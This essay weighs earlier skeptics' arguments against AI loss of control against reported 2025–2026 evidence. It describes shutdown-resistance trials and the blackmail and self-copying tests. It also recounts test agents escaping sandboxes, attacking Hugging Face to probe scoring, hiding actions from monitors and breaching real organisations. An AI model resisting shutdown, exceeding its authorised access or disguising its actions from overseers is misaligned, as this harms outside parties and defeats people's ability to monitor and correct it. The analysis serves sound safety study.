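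In less than 1% of the trials on each set of tasks, the agent confirmed that the order was genuine and still didn't stop. The agent may have been confused in some of these cases. In nearly a fifth of the failures on the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

Biyani and colleagues also ran trials in which the orders came as plain text, with no signature to check. In another set, they planted false orders to stop in files that the agents read during their work, where the correct response was to ignore them. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

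| Model | Ignored a real order, signature available | Ignored a real order, no signature | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

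Fable 5 never failed when it could check the signature on a shutdown order. When it couldn't, it ignored almost a quarter of the real orders and nearly all the false ones. Much of what looks like resistance to shutdown may therefore be doubt about who gave the order, and an agent that stopped for anyone would be easy to sabotage.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, too early to include *ShutdownMod*. It rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence pointed towards it but had serious weaknesses, not that the risk was low. None of the studies scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The sample probably favoured alarming results, since studies that find nothing get less attention. Uuk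 works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, so he had no obvious reason to play the evidence down.

### Whether the prompts caused the behaviour

The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton takes results like Anthropic's as evidence that AI already wants to survive. In July 2025 he told an audience in London about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that it would be replaced, and said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

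Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) compared Hinton's account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which had run an experiment of the kind he described. The testers had told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They had also given it an email that explained how it might copy itself. In Quanta's view, the model didn't care about shutdown until a human told it to. Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic document. He then argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it.

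Quanta's criticism is a good answer to Hinton's claim that the machines "want to survive like we do", but a weaker answer to his argument about subgoals. The testers told the model to care about renewable energy, not about staying on, so it could have derived the goal of staying on from the goal they gave it, as the coffee robot does. But they also told it that nothing else mattered, which left it with a single goal like the coffee robot's, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents with ordinary instructions.

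Anthropic's blackmail test drew a similar complaint. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger TheZvi describes an experiment suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line in the instructions. He doubts this is the whole explanation, but thinks that even if it is, people will routinely write such lines.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that the instrumental-goal argument gets intelligence wrong. If you ask a person for a cup of coffee, she said, the person doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nobody can interfere. That is true, but a person has many other goals, and fetching one cup of coffee is a bounded task. Following the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, she named the big corporation as an entity that does pursue one goal no matter what. She meant that people model their fears about AI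 on corporations, but her example also shows that intelligent people working together can pursue an open-ended objective single-mindedly, which she says is not how intelligence works.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo made a deeper objection. He told Quanta that a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a body, whose parts depend on each other and would fall apart if it acted badly. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist. On this view, self-preservation can't be a subgoal, because a system that really cared about surviving would put its existence before its owner's task.

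Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care, but an owner whose agent ignores an order to stop has the same problem whether or not the agent cares. The legal website Lawfare took this practical view of Anthropic's results, explaining the models' behaviour by the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates, without claiming that the models had true intentions.

### Boudry's defence of the skeptics

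The philosopher Maarten Boudry defended the skeptics' argument at length in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). He quoted Zador and LeCun's point about natural selection and answered Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that competition between companies and between armies already puts AI through natural selection and will make it selfish.

Boudry accepted that AI systems vary, that new ones descend from old ones, and that some do better than others. But he argued that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that AI development is more like dog breeding. A breeder who removes every dog that bites ends up with friendly dogs, and AI developers likewise keep the models that cooperate. The behavior of some recent models supports him. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, stopped nearly every time in the signed trials. However, developers also reward agents for finishing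 difficult tasks, which could lead them to treat an order to stop as an obstacle.

Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, from March 2026, deals with instrumental goals directly. He argued that a chess program's goal applies to a single game, and that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. He said designers should always give AI conditional, time-limited goals, to be pursued only while it is running and subject to further instructions. He added that they could set the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown.

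Conditional goals would work on the coffee robot. If the owner judged it only on the days when it was running, it would lose nothing by being off, so it would gain nothing by disabling the switch. The zero-reward rule works less well because the owner has to catch the robot disabling the switch. Over a year of deliveries, the rule would deter the robot only if the owner caught about three in four attempts.

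Boudry was describing how people should write goals, but they often write them differently. Anthropic's shopkeeping agents, for example, had a revenue target for the whole quarter. The comparison with chess is also too simple, because a chess program has no information about being unplugged, while an agent with access to the company's email can read that someone plans to replace it.

Boudry explained the blackmail as role-play. He argued that a language model continues a story the way its training text suggests, and that Anthropic's story strongly suggested blackmail. In the version of the essay on the website Human Progress, he still warns against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, because role-play can do real harm. Mitchell gave Quanta the same warning about bank accounts.

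If Boudry is right about role-play, though, Zador and LeCun's argument has a serious problem. They expected AI to have no survival instinct because it never evolved. But models are trained on text written by people, who did evolve, and a model that imitates them can threaten an executive or beg for its life even if no goal requires it. Imitation could also explain why some models in Anthropic's test resisted being replaced by a model that was simply better.

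Boudry makes one exception to his optimism. If AI systems escaped and copied themselves without human control, blind selection could give them a real survival drive, so he thinks self-replicating AI should probably be illegal. He also quotes Pinker's remark that we already know of an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer, and "they're called women". In a footnote, Boudry admits that women have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals. A machine with those traits might resist being shut down even if it had no drive for dominance.

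### The premise and the conclusion

Zador and LeCun were right that intelligence doesn't bring a drive for dominance with it. These tests found no developer who had built in such a drive and no model that sought power for its own sake. The models tried to avoid being replaced or to finish their tasks.

The skeptics were wrong to conclude that the behaviour people feared would therefore not appear. The blackmail in Anthropic's experiment is weak evidence against them, because Anthropic left the models no good alternative. The coding agents are better evidence, because they were working on an ordinary assignment. Some of them confirmed that an order to stop was genuine and carried on because the job wasn't finished. This resistance to shutdown counts as a small miss for the skeptics.

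This failed prediction also involved bounded programming tasks, where the coffee example predicts the weakest motive. The low rates Biyani and colleagues found when they interrupted these tasks are encouraging about agents that do such jobs, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent with a year of deliveries ahead of it.

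## The claim that developers would build in safeguards

An agent with a reason to resist its owner can do little harm if its developers have prevented it from acting on that reason. LeCun took it for granted that they would. In the 2019 comments, he wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, meaning parts of the objective that penalise harmful behaviour. A coffee-fetching robot with such a term would lose more by hurting someone than it could gain by delivering the coffee. LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

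He proposed other defences in case the safeguard terms failed. The machine's handlers could add new terms when it did something they hadn't foreseen. People could physically attack it. They could also build a second AI whose only job was to neutralise the first. He expected the second to win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked in the same discussion why we would build machines that are not aligned with our values. She called alignment a research challenge, but she expected designers to build it into the machine, which would then understand that no cup of coffee is worth a human life.

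Pinker's 2015 essay relied on common sense and feedback from slow progress, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Four years later, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he called the disaster scenarios self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant by a request. Pinker argued that weighing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them.

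His view also had historical support. Deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, largely because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics.

### The replies of 2019

Russell replied to Rossi that we build machines with the wrong values all the time. The standard method treats the objective as fixed and known, and the machine then ignores everything the objective leaves out. His example was social media software that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. If angry headlines get more clicks, the software will show users more of them, though nobody set out to make users angry.

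LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his point. Facebook, he argued, had changed the objective because it was the wrong one, and had put it into a system that was not especially clever but reached billions of people. LeCun thought this was unremarkable, because societies constantly adjust laws and incentives when bad side effects appear, and Facebook had done the same.

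LeCun and Russell both accepted that people can't foresee every consequence of an objective and must be able to change it. Facebook could correct its mistake because its software did nothing to prevent the correction. LeCun thought he and Russell might disagree about the risk of somebody accidentally building a system that had a bad, unchangeable objective and was powerful enough to threaten humanity. Russell had already given his view in a 2016 reply to Etzioni, written with the political scientist Allan Dafoe for MIT Technology Review. They argued that the danger came from AI's unpredictability and "potential irreversibility".

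Richard Mallah, who worked on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, argued that well-meaning developers might fail because there are too many exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and because companies are under strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

The Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was more sympathetic to LeCun, but he worried about people who would not take precautions. He asked how we could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily and release something dangerous, even if there were good ways to control AI. He added that this would be a concern long before superintelligence. The user who gave ChaosGPT its instructions in 2023 was such a person, although the model was too weak to do serious harm.

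Suppose 100 organisations run powerful agents, and each has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a serious mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 organisations it is less than 1%. So LeCun's forecast could be right about nearly every engineer and there would still be accidents. Bengio suspected that a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador, but not Russell, given the stakes.

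Bengio was also wary of using one AI to correct another. LeCun had suggested that if an AI became too clever for people to set its objective, an equally powerful AI could set it instead. Bengio replied that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased, and that training a system against a judge that never changes doesn't work.

### An exam that ended at another company

By 2026, developers had built most of the safeguards the skeptics expected. They trained models to refuse dangerous requests and gave them standing instructions about how to behave. They used other AI programs to block harmful requests, review agents' actions, and read the reasoning models write out as they work. They also tested new models in sandboxes, which are computers with few or no connections to the outside.

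That July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. The test's designers had unintentionally made some of these impossible by requiring the agent to use a flaw that could not be exploited.

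OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on a bounded task, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited private data, and got credentials for its internal messaging system. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

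The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to produce the proof strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got the strings. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check how they got the strings, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

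Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. This fits the earlier examples of agents that cause trouble to finish a job, without wanting to dominate.

It fits Pinker's 2019 argument less well. Several agents could tell that they were going beyond what people had asked of them. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but gave the goal as its reason for continuing. Another stopped to avoid doing unauthorised harm, then went ahead after a fellow agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused and left. So the models could interpret people's intentions, as Pinker expected, but many didn't act on what they understood.

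METR's account is detailed, but two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent only six days at OpenAI. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any removals that were important to the conclusions.

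### Why the brakes were off

OpenAI had built safeguards that could probably have prevented the attack, but it was not using most of them in this test.

| Safeguard | What it does | In the July test |
|---|---|---|
| Production instructions and scaffold | Tell the model how to behave and control how it uses tools | Not applied |
| Classifiers and automatic review | Check requests and actions, and can block them | Not applied |
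| Reasoning monitors | Read the model's written reasoning and alert staff | Not running |
| Sandbox | Separates the agent from the internet and other agents | In place, but the agents got out |

OpenAI sensibly wanted to see what the models could do without safeguards so that it could decide which ones they would need at release. It had tested the sandbox and thought it was secure, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it.

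Someone has to find out how dangerous a model is, and that can mean running it with fewer safeguards than customers get. This need for testing is a better answer to LeCun's question about the brakes than stupidity is. A more capable model has more dangers to test for and could do more harm if the sandbox failed.

The safeguards did well when OpenAI tried them afterwards. Using ChatGPT's instructions and scaffold could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by more than 99%. OpenAI also found that its reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which is encouraging for LeCun's idea of a second AI that polices the first. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would do against a new kind of misbehaviour.

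The agents had also looked for ways to fool whoever read their transcripts. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised what it did. All the cases it saw were minor, and the agents were trying to get past a check that didn't exist. But an AI that monitors another by reading its transcripts relies on them being accurate.

### Two months of feedback

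Developers did get the feedback Pinker counted on. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, another reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. By 4 July, the agents' activity had overloaded a shared service and caused an outage, so the security team closed a route it knew the agents were using and rebuilt the service. On 8 July, the day the rebuild finished, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board.

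OpenAI said the leaders who dealt with the outage did not realise that agents were messaging each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

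Pinker's comparison with table saws and space heaters fails here because a table saw does not look for a way around its blade guard, and a good guard can stay in use for decades. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when a restriction blocked them, while a newer one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. A sandbox that was good enough for last year's models may therefore fail with this year's, even if nobody has changed it.

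### Breaches at Anthropic and in Australia

Anthropic's accidents involved less ingenuity by the models and a simpler human mistake. In July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, and by September it had reported a fourth breach. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that someone had mistakenly connected the models to the internet in all four cases.

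Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional business but reached a real one with a similar name, where it downloaded users' data and deleted records. An internal research model compromised accounts unrelated to its test before backing off. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the internet, and real systems installed it. An early version of Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

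The models' assignments would have been harmless if the targets had been imaginary and the network closed, as the testers believed. Anthropic meant to keep such networks closed, but this one was open because people had set up the test wrongly, not because the models had escaped.

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government sites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used unauthorised methods to retrieve data during testing. In the Australian case, an agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server. Australian authorities were still investigating at the end of September.

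### Careless users and finished products

In October, Trajectory Labs, a company studying this problem, became an example of Bengio's careless actor. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (andreyex.ru, 2026), a Russian retelling of a report by the security site BleepingComputer, describes the company's test of how AI agents behave when their task is impossible. Trajectory Labs told agents to get the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, from a benchmark owned by Epoch AI, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up.

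About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records. The researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents were running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. OpenAI had explained in August how impossible tasks and persistent agents had led to the Hugging Face attack. Two months later, another company deliberately combined the two without disconnecting the agents from the internet.

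Nearly all these cases come from tests, where developers may have good reasons to use fewer safeguards. Agents on sale to the public have done less damage, but some have ignored limits their users set. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* cites internal posts at Meta, seen by Reuters, in which an employee complained that the company's Muse agent had read private messages without permission. Meta called such cases isolated. The same report describes two of xAI's agents at NewCore, a company that works on AI agent security. One owner had told the agent four times not to act on its own, but the two agents tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on staff accounts. They got no data.

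### Pauses, a shelved model and an accord

After the July attack, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its largest planned training run was still on hold after those two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August.

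OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The company is also training models to stop when a task turns out to be impossible. According to Fortune (2026), the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

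In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's findings, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but OpenAI found no route they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

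According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best evidence for Pinker's picture, because the company found a fault in testing and kept the product off the market, as a maker of table saws should.

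On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it. An outside auditor could have asked about the warnings of May, but the accord can't force a company to heed such warnings.

### Commercial pressure

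On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to what Mallah warned about in 2019. Bonta called the July attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI itself had reported these incidents, which were cases of losing control of agents in testing, not 80 confirmed attacks.

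The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If OpenAI is right, a bad culture at one company is a less likely explanation, but commercial pressure could still be a cause, because every laboratory faces it. The pauses are some evidence against Mallah, because OpenAI lost money and research time. But they were short, and OpenAI kept working on its products for customers during the first one.

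### Whether faults can be fixed as they appear

Engineers worked out why the early jetliners in LeCun's comparison lost their wings, and later jetliners did not have the problem. In May, OpenAI's agents gained internet access that nobody had given them. They did so again in July, on the day the company finished its repairs, and again in September, after a much bigger overhaul. The causes differed, and OpenAI said it contained the September case, so its defences may well have improved. But the same kind of failure returned after each fix, which counts against LeCun's forecast.

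Fixing one problem can also cause another. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads.

It is also unclear whether the repairs so far are sufficient. In October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research said they had found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The Decoder reported that METR has also called for independent investigations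 into whether developers' countermeasures address the root causes of misbehaviour.

Russell's warning about mistakes that people can't undo has not come true either. The companies regained control in each of these cases, and although the deleted records may be gone for good, that loss is limited to one business and its customers. The incidents do show that developers may learn of a failure only after an outsider has suffered the damage. Pinker's accident statistics also require people to be hurt first. Relying on them is an acceptable way to make table saws safer because no single accident with a table saw can be a catastrophe.

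How long that will remain true of AI agents can only be forecast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that misbehaved in the same way could take over the entire internet. His essay argued for slowing AI development. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) found no evidence linking AI to a series of American computer outages in November. An investigator of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

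None of these systems is the super-intelligent machine LeCun was talking about, and people might be far more careful with one. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were much less capable than that, had bounded tasks, and came from a company that knew the risks and employed specialists to manage them.

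## What the skeptics said and did once agents appeared

In 2019 LeCun complained that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for a machine that could work out its own strategies in the real world. In June 2022, less than three years later and five months before ChatGPT, his *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed a way to build "autonomous intelligent agents".

### A planner with fixed drives

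LeCun was still worried about inefficient learning. A self-driving system may need thousands of attempts to learn that taking a turn too fast ends badly, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours because he already knows roughly how heavy objects move. LeCun wanted to give machines a *world model*, a component that predicts the results of the machine's actions, so that they could try dangerous actions in simulation first. The machine would build this model mostly by observation.

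Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the design into six modules. Besides the world model, there is one for perception, one for short-term memory, an actor that proposes actions, a cost module that scores their results, and a configurator that sets up the others for the task. To plan, the machine would go through these steps:

1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
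2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the machine adds up the scores.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, repeating the earlier steps as needed.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, looks at the result and plans again.

With practice, the machine could turn its plans into habits and react without going through all this.

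The cost module is where LeCun put his 2019 ideas about safety. It measures the machine's "discomfort", which the machine tries to keep low over time:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …

Here s is a state of the world. IC is the intrinsic cost, a set of hard-wired drives such as avoiding extreme heat or a flat battery. TC is the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so a robot can go to the charger before its battery runs out. The weights u₁, u₂ and so on set how much each drive counts at the moment, and the critic has its own weights.

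Suppose the coffee-fetching robot finds someone standing in the doorway. Waiting adds 1 to its total cost for the delay. Shoving past avoids the delay but adds 10, because the engineers gave the robot a drive against hurting people. With both weights set to 1, the robot waits, even without a rule about doorways. Training can't erode the drive, because LeCun insisted that neither learning nor outside modification be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

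This is in tension with what LeCun said in 2019, when he expected a machine's handlers to add new terms to its objective whenever it did something they hadn't foreseen. Russell worried then about a powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could change. A drive that nobody can modify is safe only if the engineers get it right before they switch the machine on. They could correct it in the next version, and LeCun suggests that the critic could learn some new terms by watching experts, but neither helps much if the machine is already doing damage.

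The weights are another weak point because the configurator changes them to suit the task. If it cut the weight on hurting people to 0.05 to prioritize the coffee, shoving would have a cost of 0.5 and waiting would still have a cost of 1, so the robot would shove even though the drive itself had not changed. Engineers could set a minimum weight for such drives, but LeCun's equations don't include one.

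LeCun suggests making the robot find people's pain unpleasant, but it's also unclear how anyone would program that drive. An engineer can wire a robot's "hunger" to its battery gauge, but no gauge measures somebody else's pain, and LeCun doesn't allow the intrinsic cost module, which holds these drives, to learn to recognise it. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment* argues that the design could lead to kind and controllable AI only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. LeCun deserves credit for turning his remark about brakes into an engineering proposal, but the safeguards in it still need a lot of work.

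### LeCun on agents made from language models

The agents that companies went on to sell use a language model, which chooses an action by continuing a text and has no separate cost module to score the likely results. In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that this makes the model hard to control. Developers can train it to misbehave less often, but they can't build in a fixed constraint that every plan has to satisfy.

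LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company that develops world models. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026. His claim has narrowed since 2019, when he said that nobody had a design for an autonomous machine. He now says only that language models are the wrong design and won't lead to human-level intelligence.

That may turn out to be true, but agents built on language models already finish software tasks that take a skilled person hours. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine needs LeCun's kind of planner to be useful, though he could answer that programming is unusually easy to check.

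LeCun's criticism of the agents' safety has held up better. Some of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on. But if he is right about language models, his 2019 forecast looks worse. He asked then who would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective, and the largest AI companies have now built agents without the kind of safeguards he had in mind.

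LeCun still did not side with those who fear AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code to carry out most of a spying campaign. When US Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for regulation, LeCun told him on X that he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

### Ng's agentic workflows

Ng became one of the best-known promoters of agents. In March 2024, he predicted in his newsletter, The Batch, that "agentic workflows" would drive a great deal of progress that year, perhaps more than the next generation of models. He compared the usual way of using a chatbot to asking someone to write an essay from start to finish without pressing backspace. In an agentic workflow, the model might make an outline, look things up, criticise its own draft and revise it.

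Ng's evidence came from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-3.5 solved 48% of them in a single attempt, and the stronger GPT-4 solved 67%. When researchers put GPT-3.5 in a loop that let it check and correct its work, it solved up to 95%. HumanEval suits such loops because a program can test each answer, but the result still showed that much of an agent's ability can come from the software around the model.

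Ng preferred the adjective "agentic" because he was tired of arguments over what counts as a true agent, and he thought systems could be agent-like to different degrees. That makes the term very broad. He would apply it even to a tool, such as a program that always drafts, criticises and revises in the same order and then hands the result to a person.

This is consistent with what Ng said in 2015, when he saw no path to software that turns evil but didn't deny that software could act. His view of the danger has barely changed. He opposed a 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and in 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He argued that lawmakers should regulate applications and not the underlying technology, which he compared to an electric motor that can go into a blender or a guided bomb.

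Comparing AI to a motor is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but less so for an agent, because a motor never decides what to power. In July, OpenAI gave its agents a test to pass, and many of them also attacked another company.

### Etzioni, Zador and Dennett

Etzioni also co-founded an agent company, Vercept, a Seattle startup whose software operates a computer on the user's instructions, clicking and typing as a person would. Anthropic bought it in February 2026. By Etzioni's standard, Vercept's product is a tool, since the user decides what it should do. In 2024 he started TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that helped journalists detect faked images and recordings. This suggests he worried more about what people do with AI than about what AI does by itself.

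Zador co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault and colleagues, 2024), a paper about how studying the brain could make AI safer. This is compatible with his 2019 article, which denied that AI would want to dominate people but did not claim that it would be safe in every other way.

Dennett, who in 2015 had treated the machine takeover as an urban legend, became more alarmed. In May 2023 he wrote in The Atlantic that companies should face criminal penalties for making "counterfeit people", meaning AI that passes for human. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He still advised keeping AI from becoming an agent, but with more urgency than before.

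### Pinker's gadgets

Pinker wrote more about AI in these years than he had before. In June 2022 he argued with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. In Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which gives both sides, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argues that someone has to build the goal in and that no machine can know everything about its environment. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

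This was a new form of his 2015 argument about demand. He asked why anybody would want a machine with human intelligence when they could have the best possible translator, babysitter or dishwasher-emptier, and who would care whether the best driver was also good with children.

Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence, but he gave an example that he thought anyone would accept. An AI that thought exactly like Einstein but a thousand times faster would get from the physics of 1904 to special relativity in a few hours. Pinker replied that a thousandfold increase in speed hardly helps with a search that grows exponentially, as he thought the search for scientific theories must, and that faster thinking would not make experiments run any faster.

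Aaronson answered the first argument well, saying that his AI already shared Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that search. The second argument is stronger because, by Amdahl's law, the experiments would limit how fast an AI could make discoveries. But it does little to show that AI can't become an agent, and most programming experiments take seconds.

Some of Pinker's remarks in that exchange have dated badly. He pointed out that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, and attributed this to its inability to represent people's intentions. He doubted that larger models would avoid the silly mistakes that critics had found in GPT-3. He did hedge with "perhaps", and he admitted that such networks had already proved his intuitions about their abilities wrong.

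The following year Pinker discussed the subject by email with the political writer Richard Hanania. In one of his harsher paragraphs, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complains that people who fear AI pile one dubious assumption on another, which "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". His point about probability is right. If an argument needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

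But the overall probability rises as steps come true. Suppose two of the five were that companies would build general-purpose agents and that some agents would break rules to finish a job. Both had happened by late 2026. Using the same invented 80% chance for each step, the chance that the remaining three all happen is 0.8³, or 51%. Pinker can still dispute those three, which would include the hardest to establish, that people would be unable to regain control.

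### Pinker's debate with Deutsch

In late 2023 the podcaster Joseph Walker hosted a conversation between Pinker and the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, titled *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch expected that people would one day build machines with fully general intelligence, though he saw no sign of them yet. Pinker said he would prefer to build AI "as tools rather than as agents or rivals". Like Dennett, he was giving advice, so the existence of agents in 2026 doesn't make his statement a failed forecast.

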